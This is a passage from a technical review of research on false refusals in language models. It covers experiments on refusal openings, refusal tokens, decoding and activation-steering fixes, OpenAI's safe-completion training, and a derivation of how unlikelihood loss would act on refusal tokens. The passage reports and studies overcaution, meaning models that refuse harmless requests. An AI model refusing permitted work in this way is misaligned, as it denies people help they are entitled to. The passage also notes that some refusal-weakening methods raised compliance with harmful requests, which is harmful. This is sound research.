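Two measurements on Llama-3.1-8B support this interpretation. The first is the entropy of the first token, which is low when one or two tokens have most of the probability. Training with the statement gave lower entropy than training on reasons alone, both on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous. For the second, Kim and Kim removed words from the requests to see which ones most affected that entropy. After training with the statement, the influential words were alarming ones in 48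 of 79 XSTest requests and words important to the meaning in only 7. After training on reasons alone, they were important to the meaning in 78. Sorting words this way takes some judgement, but the difference is very large.

Another experiment tied the statement to particular words. Kim and Kim chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained five models, each with the statement only on the roughly 51 responses to requests containing one of them. The results were mixed:

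- For "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing the word fell from 88% to 72%, and hardly changed in the models trained on other words.
- For "kill", it fell from 82% to 76%, which is only three requests out of 50.
- For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in each of the other four models, so most of that drop had nothing to do with the word.

The refusal statement had a similar effect without any training. Kim and Kim put a few example conversations in the prompt of the base Llama model, two of them about safety. The model complied with 81% of XSTest requests when the safety examples gave only reasons, and 52% when they also included a refusal statement. It probably just copied the pattern in the examples. The gradient can't explain this result, since the model's parameters never changed.

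These experiments are strong evidence that a fixed opening in fine-tuning data can cause false refusals, because they held almost everything else constant. The size of the effect in commercial models is less certain, since their developers use far more data and also reinforcement learning. Fixed openings aren't the only cause of false refusals either. Llama still failed to comply with one in five XSTest requests after training on the best version of the data.

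### Separating requests that look alike

Lu and colleagues trace false refusals to the similarity between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Their analysis describes how a training step on request x changes the probability of a first token y for another request x′:

Δ log P(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Here η is the step size and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits for x. K measures how similarly the logits for the two requests depend on the model's parameters, and A converts the resulting change in the logits for x′ into a change in log probability. If K is large, training the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′.

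Suppose training raises the logit of a refusal opening by 2 on a harmful request, and that 80% of this increase carries over to the question about killing a Python process. If the opening had a probability of 0.20 there, it would rise to about 0.55, enough for greedy decoding to produce a refusal. (These numbers are invented.)

Lu and colleagues found that K between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes, measured on small samples of each, was high and barely changed during safety training. So before safety training they added a stage called contrastive refinement, which trains the model's earlier layers to give the two kinds of request less similar activations. Ordinary safety training follows, and its effect on harmful requests should then carry over less to the harmless ones.

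The table compares ordinary safety training with the same training after refinement. It leaves out XSTest, because the refinement stage used XSTest's harmless requests.

| Model | Training | Compliance on OR-Bench | Compliance on OKTest | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| | With refinement | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34% | 87% | 95% |
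| | With refinement | 71% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 59% | 89% | 93% |
| | With refinement | 85% | 92% | 91% |

False refusals fell in all three models, with little loss of safety in the two larger ones and a gain in the smallest. Adding the same harmless requests to the ordinary training data worked less well: it raised compliance on OR-Bench to only 53% for Qwen2.5-7B and left it at 59% for Llama.

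In the smallest model, ordinary safety training had made refusal openings more probable even for general requests. Lu and colleagues found that after refinement, these openings were more probable only for harmful requests.

The method can make answers worse. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers, it chose those of the two larger refined models only about 46% of the time. Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%.

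### A refusal token with an adjustable threshold

*Refusal Tokens* deliberately gives responses a fixed opening, with one special token for refusing and one for answering. Jain and colleagues tested the tokens in Llama-3 8B using CoCoNot, a dataset that covers unsafe requests and requests a model should decline for other reasons, such as missing information. Its training set has about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 near misses, which resemble the refused requests but deserve an answer.

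| Training data | Special tokens | Near misses refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | No | 31.8% | 99.2% |
| Refusals only | Yes | 32.9% | 99.5% |
| Refusals and near misses | No | 18.2% | 99.2% |
| Refusals and near misses | Yes | 13.3% | 99.5% |

The special tokens reduced false refusals only when the training data included near misses, and the near misses helped more than the tokens did. Changing the threshold doesn't make the model better at distinguishing near misses from requests it should refuse. When Jain and colleagues set the threshold to 0.1, which makes refusals easier to trigger, the model refused more of the requests it should refuse, but it also refused 22.8% of near misses, up from 13.3%.

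A separate token for each type of refusal gives finer control. Lowering the threshold for two of the five types increased refusals of those types by 5 and 8 percentage points, while refusals of near misses rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. An operator could use this to get, for example, more refusals of unanswerable questions without changing how the model handles safety-related requests.

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline questions about events too recent for it to know. It then refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding to the training data an equal number of dated questions that the model could answer prevented this. The refusals it was taught had nothing to do with harm, so the increase looks like a rise in the early-token refusal prior itself.

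Even an explicit label at the start of a response doesn't fully determine what follows. After the answering token, 46 of 323 responses (14%) were still refusals. After the refusal token, 29 of 1,048 responses were answers, and many of these opened with a disclaimer, for instance that an AI has no personal opinions.

### Adjusting the first tokens during decoding

Qi, Lyu and colleagues change the probabilities of refusal tokens during generation, without training the model. They illustrate false refusal with a question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. Qwen3-8B gave "I" a probability of 60.8% as the first token, "As" 20.7%, "It" 16.1%, "Kill" 0.9% and "Sure" 0.4%. They conclude that the model recognises the helpful alternatives but fails to choose them. This reads too much into the numbers. The softmax gives every token some probability, so 0.4% for "Sure" is little evidence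 that the model had recognised the question as harmless.

Adaptive contrastive decoding compares the model's token probabilities with and without an instruction to refuse everything, to find which tokens the instruction favours. If the model would choose a similar token with similar confidence in both cases, the method makes refusal tokens more likely. Otherwise it makes them less likely. It adjusts only the first few tokens, where Qi, Lyu and colleagues found that this comparison clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless look-alikes.

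They also tested a version that weakens the refusal tokens for every request. The table gives refusal rates averaged over three sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones.

| Model | Requests | Unchanged | Always weakened | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmless | 32.6% | 10.0% | 16.6% |
| | Harmful | 99.3% | 95.4% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Harmless | 41.2% | 28.1% | 33.0% |
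| | Harmful | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless | 14.8% | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| | Harmful | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Always weakening the tokens gave the fewest false refusals but also removed some warranted ones, most clearly in Llama. The adaptive version kept most of the benefit and almost all of the warranted refusals. An unlikelihood loss that makes refusal openings less likely regardless of the request could also remove warranted refusals.

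According to the abstract, the adaptive method increased refusals of harmful requests by 0.13 percentage points. The averages in the results give an increase of about 0.07 points, and both figures are too small to matter. The method leaves many false refusals. Gemma still refused 62.6% of the OR-Bench requests, down from 78.7%.

### Removing a false-refusal direction

Wang and colleagues instead change the activations that lead to a refusal opening, building on the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. They estimated a second direction from harmless requests that models tend to refuse. This direction overlapped with the ordinary refusal direction, and removing it also weakened warranted refusals. They therefore subtracted the overlap from the second direction and removed only the remainder from the activations. They chose among candidate directions by their effect on the first token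 of the response.

They tested five Gemma and Llama chat models, and compliance on OR-Bench rose by 13 to 51 percentage points in all of them. But they had also used OR-Bench requests to find the direction. On OKTest, which they had not used to find it, compliance changed by anywhere from a loss of one point to a gain of six. Compliance with harmful test requests fell slightly in two models and rose in three, and the largest rise was from 1.6% to 5.4%.

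Later tests by other researchers found more side effects. When Lu and colleagues applied a version of the method to their own safety-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, compliance on OR-Bench rose from 34% to 71%, matching contrastive refinement, but GPT-4o-mini rated the modified model's answers better only 36% of the time. In their Llama-3-8B, the method lowered OR-Bench compliance from 59% to 53%. Qi, Lyu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct the method cut false refusals from 32.6% to 21.8%, but also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 99.3% to 96.3%.

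The overlap between the two directions also limits what the method can do. With the shared part fully protected, Llama-2-7B still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. Wang and colleagues could make it answer by protecting less of the shared part, but the model then complied with more harmful requests.

### Rewarding the whole response

In 2025 OpenAI moved its safety training away from the brief stock refusal that Mu and colleagues had described as ideal a year earlier. For GPT-5, it instead rewarded responses for being as helpful as its safety rules allowed (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

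"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" argues that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes it depend too much on how a request sounds. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It gave an unsafe answer to the one that read like an engineering problem and a stock refusal to the one that sounded more suspicious.

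The new training starts with examples of three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly, gives only general guidance where details could be dangerous, and otherwise declines with a brief reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then scores each final response with

r = h × s

where s is its safety and h its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a well-explained refusal.

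The scores in this example are invented. A dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. Adding useful alternatives could raise h, and therefore the reward, to 0.5. A full answer to the Python question could get a reward of 1, so a stock refusal there would lose most of the available reward.

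This also changes which tokens matter in training. Under Young's analysis, tokens add nothing to the gradient of expected harm once earlier tokens have determined the harm. But a response's helpfulness still depends on later tokens, even after a refusal opening, so those tokens continue to affect the reward. This is an inference from the two papers, and it doesn't guarantee that the model becomes better at stopping a harmful answer.

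Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, as well as o3 and GPT-5. They sampled four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In the controlled comparison, the model trained with the new approach was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. They also report that failures were less severe and responses were much more helpful.

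The helpfulness score is only an indirect measure of false refusals. It is averaged over only the responses judged safe, and that set differs between models. OpenAI also revised its rules on illicit behaviour to allow general information about some subjects that models previously had to refuse. This changed what counts as a false refusal, which may explain some of the difference between o3 and GPT-5.

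GPT-5's response to the fireworks question still began "Sorry—I can't help", but it went on to recommend safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. A test that checks only the opening words would treat this the same as o3's one-line refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for a similar result by steering a model's activations while it writes. It doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but makes the refusals more explanatory and constructive, so it should improve false refusals without reducing their number.

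## The unlikelihood loss applied to refusal openings

A developer who knows which words begin a model's false refusals can also use the unlikelihood loss to train the model directly against those words. Researchers have used this loss to reduce repetition, contradictions in dialogue and wrong solutions to math problems. Nobody appears to have published a test on refusal openings, but the loss is simple enough that much of its effect on them can be calculated.

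### A loss made to stop repetition

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced the loss in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) because language models of the time tended to repeat themselves. Given a line about a plane in trouble, one model wrote "We're going to crash" over and over. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token and lowers the probability of all others, without singling out the ones that would start a repetition.

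Welleck and colleagues therefore added a penalty on negative candidates, tokens that should be unlikely at a given position. If C is the set of candidates at position t and yₜ is the correct token, the token-level loss is

−log P(yₜ | …) − α Σ log(1 − P(c | …)), summed over every c in C

The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss. The second is zero when every candidate has probability 0, and it grows without limit as any candidate's probability approaches 1. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty.

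To stop repetition, "Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" penalizes all the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next one. That choice is crude, because people repeat words too. In the paper's human text, 49% of next tokens had already appeared in the preceding 128 words. On a request that should be answered, a refusal opening is much more likely to be a mistake than a repeated word is.

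The token-level loss covers only positions in the training text, so it never penalises text the model generates. Welleck and colleagues therefore proposed a sequence-level form. The model reads 50 tokens of real text and generates the next 100, and the loss penalises each generated token that belongs to a repeated phrase. Generated text has no correct next token, so this form contains only the penalty. They alternated it with ordinary training.

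The gradient shows how the token-level loss pushes each logit, where a positive push raises the logit and a negative one lowers it. With a single candidate of probability p_c, the pushes are

correct token: 1 − m × p(correct)

candidate: −(1 + α) × p_c

any other token i: −m × pᵢ

where m = 1 − α × p_c / (1 − p_c). Without the penalty, α is 0 and m is 1, which gives the pushes of ordinary likelihood training.

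### Penalising refusals of harmless requests

To use the loss against false refusals, a developer needs a set of requests that the model should answer, each with a good answer. Let R be the set of tokens with which the model's refusals begin. At the first position of the response to such a request x, the loss is

−log P(y₁ | x) − α Σ log(1 − P(c | x)), summed over every c in R other than y₁

where y₁ is the first token of the good answer. For the question about killing a Python process, y₁ could be "To", and R could contain "I", "Sorry" and "As". The later tokens of the answer get the ordinary likelihood loss. Harmful requests in the training data keep their refusals as targets and get no penalty, although the penalty can still affect them through the parameters they share with harmless requests.

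The penalty pulls on a candidate's logit with strength α × p_c, so the pull is strongest where the model is most likely to refuse. At α = 1, the pull is 0.80 when "I" has a probability of 0.80, but only 0.02 on a harmless request that the model already answers, where "I" might have a probability of 0.02.

### Why not simply minimise the log-probability?

A more obvious penalty would be to minimise log p_c itself, which reverses ordinary training. Researchers call this gradient ascent and use it in unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular texts. Its gradient on the candidate's logit has size 1 − p_c, so it is weak when the candidate is probable and grows as the candidate becomes rare.

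| Probability of the candidate | Pull of the unlikelihood loss | Pull when minimising log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

For false refusals this difference is large. Suppose a training batch contains ten harmless requests. The model would refuse one, giving "I" a probability of 0.80, and answer the other nine, giving "I" a probability of 0.02 each time. Under the unlikelihood loss, the ten pulls add up to 0.98, and about 82% of that comes from the false refusal. If the loss minimised log-probability instead, they would add up to 9.02, and only about 2% would come from the false refusal. The other 98% would lower the probability of "I" on requests the model would already answer.

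By the chain rule, the gradient of −log(1 − p_c) equals the gradient of log p_c multiplied by the candidate's odds, p_c / (1 − p_c). For one candidate at one position, the two penalties therefore have logit gradients that point in the same direction and differ only in size.

Log-probability also has no minimum, because log p_c falls without limit as p_c approaches 0. Adding the likelihood loss for the correct token at the same position doesn't give it one. The sum, −log p(correct) + log p_c, equals the candidate's logit minus the correct token's logit, so the pushes remain −1 and +1 however far apart the two logits are. The unlikelihood loss with its likelihood term can't fall below zero, and its pushes fade as the correct token's probability approaches 1.

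In unlearning experiments, a model trained by gradient ascent can quickly lose its usefulness and then produce gibberish, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) calls "catastrophic collapse". The paper attributes this to the fact that every step can change the output by a constant amount. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves plain gradient ascent out of its comparison of 14 unlearning methods because the loss on text the model was meant to retain exploded within tens of steps. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports gibberish even when training includes a term for retained text.

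These experiments lowered the probability of whole texts, so they can't be used to predict how badly a penalty on a few opening tokens would damage a model. But the damage would have the same cause, a training pressure that doesn't weaken.

### One training step in numbers

In this invented example, a model reads a harmless request and gives "I" a probability of 0.80, "Sorry" 0.08, "To" 0.06, "As" 0.03 and everything else 0.03. The good answer begins with "To", only "I" is a candidate, and α is 1. In the table, everything else counts as one token, and the updated probabilities are based on the assumption that one training step moves each logit by half its push.

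| First token | Before | Push, likelihood alone | After | Push, penalty on "I" | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.70 | −1.60 | 0.58 |
| "Sorry" | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.10 | +0.24 | 0.15 |
| "To" | 0.06 | +0.94 | 0.12 | +1.18 | 0.17 |
| "As" | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.04 | +0.09 | 0.05 |
| Everything else | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.04 | +0.09 | 0.05 |

The penalty doubles the push against "I" and somewhat strengthens the push towards "To". It also reverses the push on "Sorry" and "As" from down to up. Likelihood training pushes "Sorry" down by its probability, 0.08. The penalty pushes it up by 0.08 times the odds of "I", which are 4, so the total is −0.08 + 0.32 = +0.24. At α = 1, the upward push is larger whenever the candidate's odds exceed 1, or its probability exceeds 0.5. For other values of α, the probability threshold is 1/(1 + α). Above it, the loss pushes up every token that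 isn't a candidate, whether that token would begin an answer or another refusal.

A push on a logit is not the same as a change in probability. Under likelihood training alone, the logit of "Sorry" goes down, yet its probability rises from 0.08 to 0.10. The softmax compares each logit with all the others, so for a small step of size η,

change in pᵢ ≈ η × pᵢ × (push on i − average push)

where the average gives each token a weight equal to its probability. "I" has most of the weight, which makes the average −0.59. "Sorry" gains because its push of −0.08 is well above that.

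Trying to remove a rare refusal opening can also make the common one more likely. Minimising the log-probability of "As", without a likelihood term, pushes up the logits of "To" and "I" in proportion to their probabilities, 0.06 and 0.80. After a step of the same size, the probability of "I" rises from 0.80 to 0.86, and that of "To" falls from 0.06 to about 0.045. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of one output moves probability largely to whichever other output was already the most likely, and the effect is stronger when the penalised output is rare. The unlikelihood loss largely avoids the problem in this case, because its gradient on the logit of a token with probability 0.03 is only 0.03, and the probability of "I" would rise to just 0.802.

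All these figures assume that training can move each logit separately, which isn't possible in a real network with shared parameters.

### How strong the penalty should be

*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss to make a model less confident in wrong solutions to mathematics problems. It recommends a very small α, such as 0.0001, and warns that the loss can become unstable. The push on every other token contains the candidate's odds as a factor, which is 99 when the candidate's probability is 0.99 and approaches infinity as the probability approaches 1.

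Although the factor grows, the pushes on the other tokens don't, because each push is the factor multiplied by the token's own probability. When the candidate's probability is 0.99, the other tokens share only 0.01, so their pushes from the penalty add up to 0.99. In general, they add up to α × p_c, which exactly balances the pull on the candidate.

A small α may still be sensible for their purpose. They penalise every token of a wrong solution, including its many correct steps and ordinary words, and a strong penalty on those could do real damage. A penalty on refusal openings applies to a few chosen tokens at one position. With α at 0.0001, it would add only 0.00008 to the push of 0.80 against "I" and have practically no effect.

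### An objection about the push on the target

In ordinary training, the push on the correct token shrinks as its probability grows. Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*, object that the unlikelihood loss can reverse this relationship. When the candidate's probability is above 1/(1 + α), m is negative, and the push on the correct token, 1 − m × p(correct), increases with the token's probability. They conclude that training would then lower the correct token's probability to make the gradient smaller.

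Their observation about the gradient is right. In the example, m is −3, so the push on "To" is 1.18 when "To" has a probability of 0.06. If the probability of "To" were 0.15 and that of "I" stayed at 0.80, the push would be 1.45.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because gradient descent lowers the loss, not the size of the gradient. The sign of the push determines which way a logit moves, and the push on the correct token is always positive. When α = 1 and the candidate's probability is above 0.5, that push is also larger than the push on any other token, so a step that moves the logits this way must raise the correct token's probability.

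In this example, the model also leaves the unusual range within two steps. After the first step, the probability of "I" is 0.58, and the push on "To" has dropped from 1.18 to 1.07, even though "To" has become almost three times as probable. After a second step of the same size, the probability of "I" is 0.37, which is below the threshold, and the push on "To" has fallen to 0.86.

As an alternative, Lin, Han and Joty propose ScaleGrad, which temporarily multiplies the probabilities of the tokens it favours by a number γ below 1, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This understates the favoured tokens' probabilities, so the ordinary likelihood loss pushes harder towards a favoured token when it is the correct one. They developed ScaleGrad to reduce repetition, but it could be applied to refusals by favouring every token outside R. With γ at 0.2 and all three refusal openings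 in R, the push against "I" in the example would be 0.86, barely more than the 0.80 of likelihood training. The method would make more difference later in training. If "I" were down to 0.07 and the other two openings had almost disappeared, the push against "I" would be 0.27, compared with 0.14 for the unlikelihood loss at α = 1.

### Several refusal openings at once

A penalty on "I" alone pushes "Sorry" up, and penalising "I", "Sorry" and "As" together does not always fix this. The published loss has a separate term for each candidate. Each term pushes its own candidate down and every other token up, including the other candidates, so a rare candidate can end up with a net upward push. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in its analysis of the penalty for repetition.

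A different version would penalise the total probability of the candidates, P_R, with a single term:

−α log(1 − P_R)

The push on every candidate is then −(1 + α) × p_c, regardless of the other candidates' probabilities. The comparison between the two versions is derived from the formulas, not taken from a published result, and uses the same invented probabilities as before, with α = 1.

| First token | Push, one by one | After | Push, summed | After |
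|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | −1.51 | 0.59 | −1.60 | 0.57 |
| "Sorry" | +0.16 | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.12 |
| "To" | +1.19 | 0.17 | +1.55 | 0.21 |
| "As" | +0.06 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Everything else | +0.09 | 0.05 | +0.27 | 0.05 |

Penalising the candidates separately pushes "Sorry" up by 0.16, while penalising their sum pushes it down by the same amount. After one step, the three openings have a combined probability of 0.78 with separate penalties and 0.74 with the summed penalty. The total was also 0.78 with "I" as the only candidate, so penalising the other two separately did not reduce it further in that step. Even with the summed penalty, "Sorry" becomes more probable at first because "I" falls much faster.

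With the likelihood term included, a candidate goes up when the odds of the other candidates add up to more than 1 + 1/α. At α = 1, a single other candidate causes this if its probability is above two thirds. Below the threshold, the other candidates still weaken the penalty. For example, Qwen3-8B gives "I" a probability of 0.61 and "As" 0.21 on the Call of Duty question. If those were the only two candidates, the push on "As" would be −0.09 when they are penalized one by one and −0.41 with the summed penalty.

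*Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2019) describes a rough parallel in classification, where classifiers were trained on examples labelled with several classes they did not belong to. Treating each set of wrong labels as a whole worked better than splitting it into single labels. This makes the summed penalty plausible but does not show that it would work better in a language model, because the paper used a different loss and a refusal is not a class label.

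The summed penalty has a weakness of its own. It pushes up all the tokens outside the list more strongly, and some of those, such as "Unfortunately", may begin refusals that the developer forgot. Jiang and colleagues proposed a contrastive loss that avoids this by comparing the candidates only with the correct token:

log(1 + Σ exp(z_c − z(correct))), summed over every candidate c

where z is a token's logit. In the example, it would push "I" down by 0.82, "Sorry" by 0.08 and "As" by 0.03, push "To" up by 0.94, and leave everything else alone. They add the ordinary likelihood loss, which pushes the remaining tokens slightly down. They tested it on repetition and dialogue, not refusals.

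### Which words to penalise

Some good answers also begin with "I", and penalizing a list of first tokens can make them less likely. The loss removes "I" from the penalized candidates when the good answer starts with it, but the penalty on other examples still lowers its probability. Suppose 10% of the good answers begin with "I" and the model can't tell in advance which ones. Likelihood training alone would give "I" a probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. The penalty divides those odds by 1 + α, which at α = 1 gives 1 to 18, or a probability of about 0.05.

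Longer lists of refusal phrases make the problem worse. The phrases that Lu and colleagues used to measure refusal include "No,", "It is not appropriate" and "It is not recommended to". A penalty on the first tokens of these phrases would also discourage direct answers that begin with "No" or "It".

Ideally, the penalty would apply to "cannot" after "I" and not to "I" itself. He and Glass had a similar problem in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019), when they trained dialogue models not to give malicious replies. They wanted to penalise only "take my revenge" in "i shall take my revenge", but almost every word in the unwanted sentences became less likely.

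If the training text is a good answer that begins with "To", the token-level loss can't penalise "cannot" after an opening "I", because the text has no such opening. The sequence-level loss can, because it applies to text the model generates itself. If the model's response to a harmless request opened with "I cannot", the loss would penalise "cannot" in that position.

Another option is to penalise the probability of the whole phrase. If "I" has a probability of 0.80 and "cannot" follows it with a probability of 0.90, the phrase has a probability of 0.72. The loss −log(1 − 0.72) would have a gradient of 0.51 for the logit of "I" and 0.26 for that of "cannot". It would still mostly discourage "I", because lowering that logit reduces the probability of the phrase more. This too is derived from the formulas.

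Some refusals contain no phrase that a developer could list. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, extend the method to cases where negative candidates are hard to specify by adding reinforcement learning with one score for each text the model writes. They tested this only on repetition, where the score was the share of four-word phrases that were not repeats. They suggest that a classifier could supply the score for other faults. Scoring each token separately did not work for them. For false refusals, a classifier could judge whether the whole response answers the request, which would also catch a refusal that begins politely with "To".

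## What a penalty on refusal openings changes and what it leaves in place

Nobody appears to have tested an unlikelihood penalty on false refusals, so predictions about its effect are based on the gradient of the loss and on experiments with related methods.

The closest experiment is in *Every Sample Counts* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning under constraints, which compared how probable refusals were in Llama-2-7B after several kinds of training. A penalty with the same fixed strength for all prompts was much too strong for refusals of safe prompts and too weak for refusals of unsafe ones. When training adjusted the penalty's strength to meet an average target, refusals of unsafe prompts became more probable, but less evenly. The experiment measured whole refusals rather than opening tokens, but it suggests that one strength won't suit both safe and unsafe requests.

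### Wording against decision

When a penalty makes a model less likely to open with "I", the model may answer more often, or it may keep refusing in other words. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request nine times in ten, usually opening with "I", and begins all its answers with "To". Suppose also that training lowers the probability of opening with "I" from 0.80 to 0.10.

| | Before | Only the wording changes | The decision changes |
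|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Other refusal openings | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| "To" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Penalty on "I" | 1.61 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood loss for "To" | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.12 |

The penalty is the same in both outcomes, although the model still refuses 90% of the time in one and only 11% in the other. The likelihood loss for the good answer favours the second outcome, but it applies only to requests in the training data. On other harmless requests, the model may have learned little more than to avoid starting with "I".

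A model can refuse in many other ways. Li and colleagues describe implicit refusals, such as "My guidelines won't allow me to do it" and "I don't feel comfortable", and responses that merely propose another topic. A refusal can also follow a preface that begins "I would like to point out", in which case a penalty on the first few tokens does not apply to the refusing words.

The available evidence is mixed. When Howard and colleagues raised the sampling temperature on harmful requests, stock openings became much rarer but refusals hardly did, so the change was mostly in wording. But on harmless requests, Qi, Lyu and colleagues got far fewer refusals by always weakening the refusal tokens, even though their classifier should have counted refusals worded differently. They did not test models with 70 billion parameters or more.

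The difference makes sense if the opening words decide only borderline cases. A penalty would then turn many borderline false refusals into answers. When the model's activations strongly favour a false refusal before the response begins, the penalty would mostly just change its wording. A method that changes the activations, like that of Wang and colleagues, acts closer to the cause of these refusals.

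### Beyond the first position

When the good answer begins with "To", token-level training lowers the probability of "I" as the first token but never trains on the text that would follow "I". Suppose the probability of "I" falls from 0.80 to 0.10, while the probability of "cannot" after "I" stays at 0.95. The probability of a response that begins "I cannot" then falls from 0.76 to 0.095, but whenever the model samples "I", it is as likely to refuse as before. A user who asked ten times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one such refusal.

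Greedy decoding would hide the problem, because "I" would no longer be the most likely opening token. Lu and colleagues warn that a refusal that retains some probability can resurface after a small change to the request or the decoding method.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. Let S be the probability that a response meets some standard, which here means answering the harmless request. For a small change in the next-token probabilities,

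ΔS ≈ Σ P(prefix) × Σᵢ q(i) × ΔP(i | prefix)

The first sum runs over all possible beginnings of a response, and q(i) is the probability that the response will meet the standard if token i comes next. Suppose "cannot" always leads to a refusal and any other word after "I" leads to an answer. Lowering the probability of "cannot" after "I" from 0.95 to 0.10 would then raise S by 0.68 if "I" had a probability of 0.80, but by only 0.085 if the probability of "I" had already fallen to 0.10.

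The unchanged second token thus has little effect on the average response. But later training that raised the probability of "I" again would bring back the old refusal. Huang and colleagues also found that after other fine-tuning weakens a model's alignment, the model relearns it faster than it first learned it. A new round of safety training might therefore quickly restore the suppressed false refusals.

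The sequence-level loss reaches the second token only in responses where the model samples "I" first. To collect 100 responses that begin "I cannot", a developer would need about 130 attempts at first and more than 1,000 once the probability of "I" had fallen to 0.10. The developer could stop each attempt after a few tokens, which would save computation but miss refusals that come later in the response. The developer also needs a phrase list or a classifier to identify refusals.

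It may be simpler to include good answers that begin with "I", such as "I'd use the kill command". The token-level loss can then penalise "cannot" after "I" and raise the probability of a suitable word at the same position.

### Likelihood displacement

Training against one response can also lower the probability of the response developers want to keep. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and study it in DPO. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response falls from −10 to −15 and the rejected one from −10 to −30, the gap grows by 15. The loss falls even though the preferred response is now less probable, and the probability that both responses lost goes to other responses.

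The effect appears even in a very small experiment. Razin and colleagues gave models a statement and had them agree or disagree in a single word. They first trained each model on the preferred words with supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
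|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |

In the first three rows, the preferred and rejected words mean nearly the same thing, and words with a different or opposite meaning gained probability, as did variants of the preferred word. In the last row, the two words are opposites. The fall in probability was even larger there, but it was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "yes".

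The explanation lies in how a model computes logits. Each logit is the inner product of the network's final activation, the hidden embedding, with a fixed-length vector for that token, its unembedding. In a simplified model that treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters, Razin and colleagues show that for any third token z,

rate of change of log P(z) ∝ W_z · (W_preferred − W_rejected) + a term common to all such tokens

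where W is an unembedding. Give each word two invented coordinates, one for agreement and one for how common it is. If "No" is (−1, 1) and "Never" is (−1.2, −0.5), the difference is (0.2, 1.5). Nearly all the disagreement has cancelled. "Yes", at (1, 1), has an inner product of 1.7 with the difference, so training favours it.

Refusals can behave in the same way. Razin and colleagues had each model write two responses to each of a set of harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to choose when both responses were of the same kind. Training on these pairs with DPO was meant only to strengthen refusals, but it weakened them.

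| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The figures are for the training requests, and refusals fell by similar amounts on test requests. The models already refused most of the requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training one refusal against another resembles training "No" against "Never". Training only on pairs of non-refusals also reduced refusals, which suggests that the similarity of the responses matters more than whether they are refusals.

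They therefore propose filtering out pairs that are too similar. Let a be the average hidden embedding over the positions of the preferred response, and b the average for the rejected one. The length-normalised version of their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

a · b − a · a

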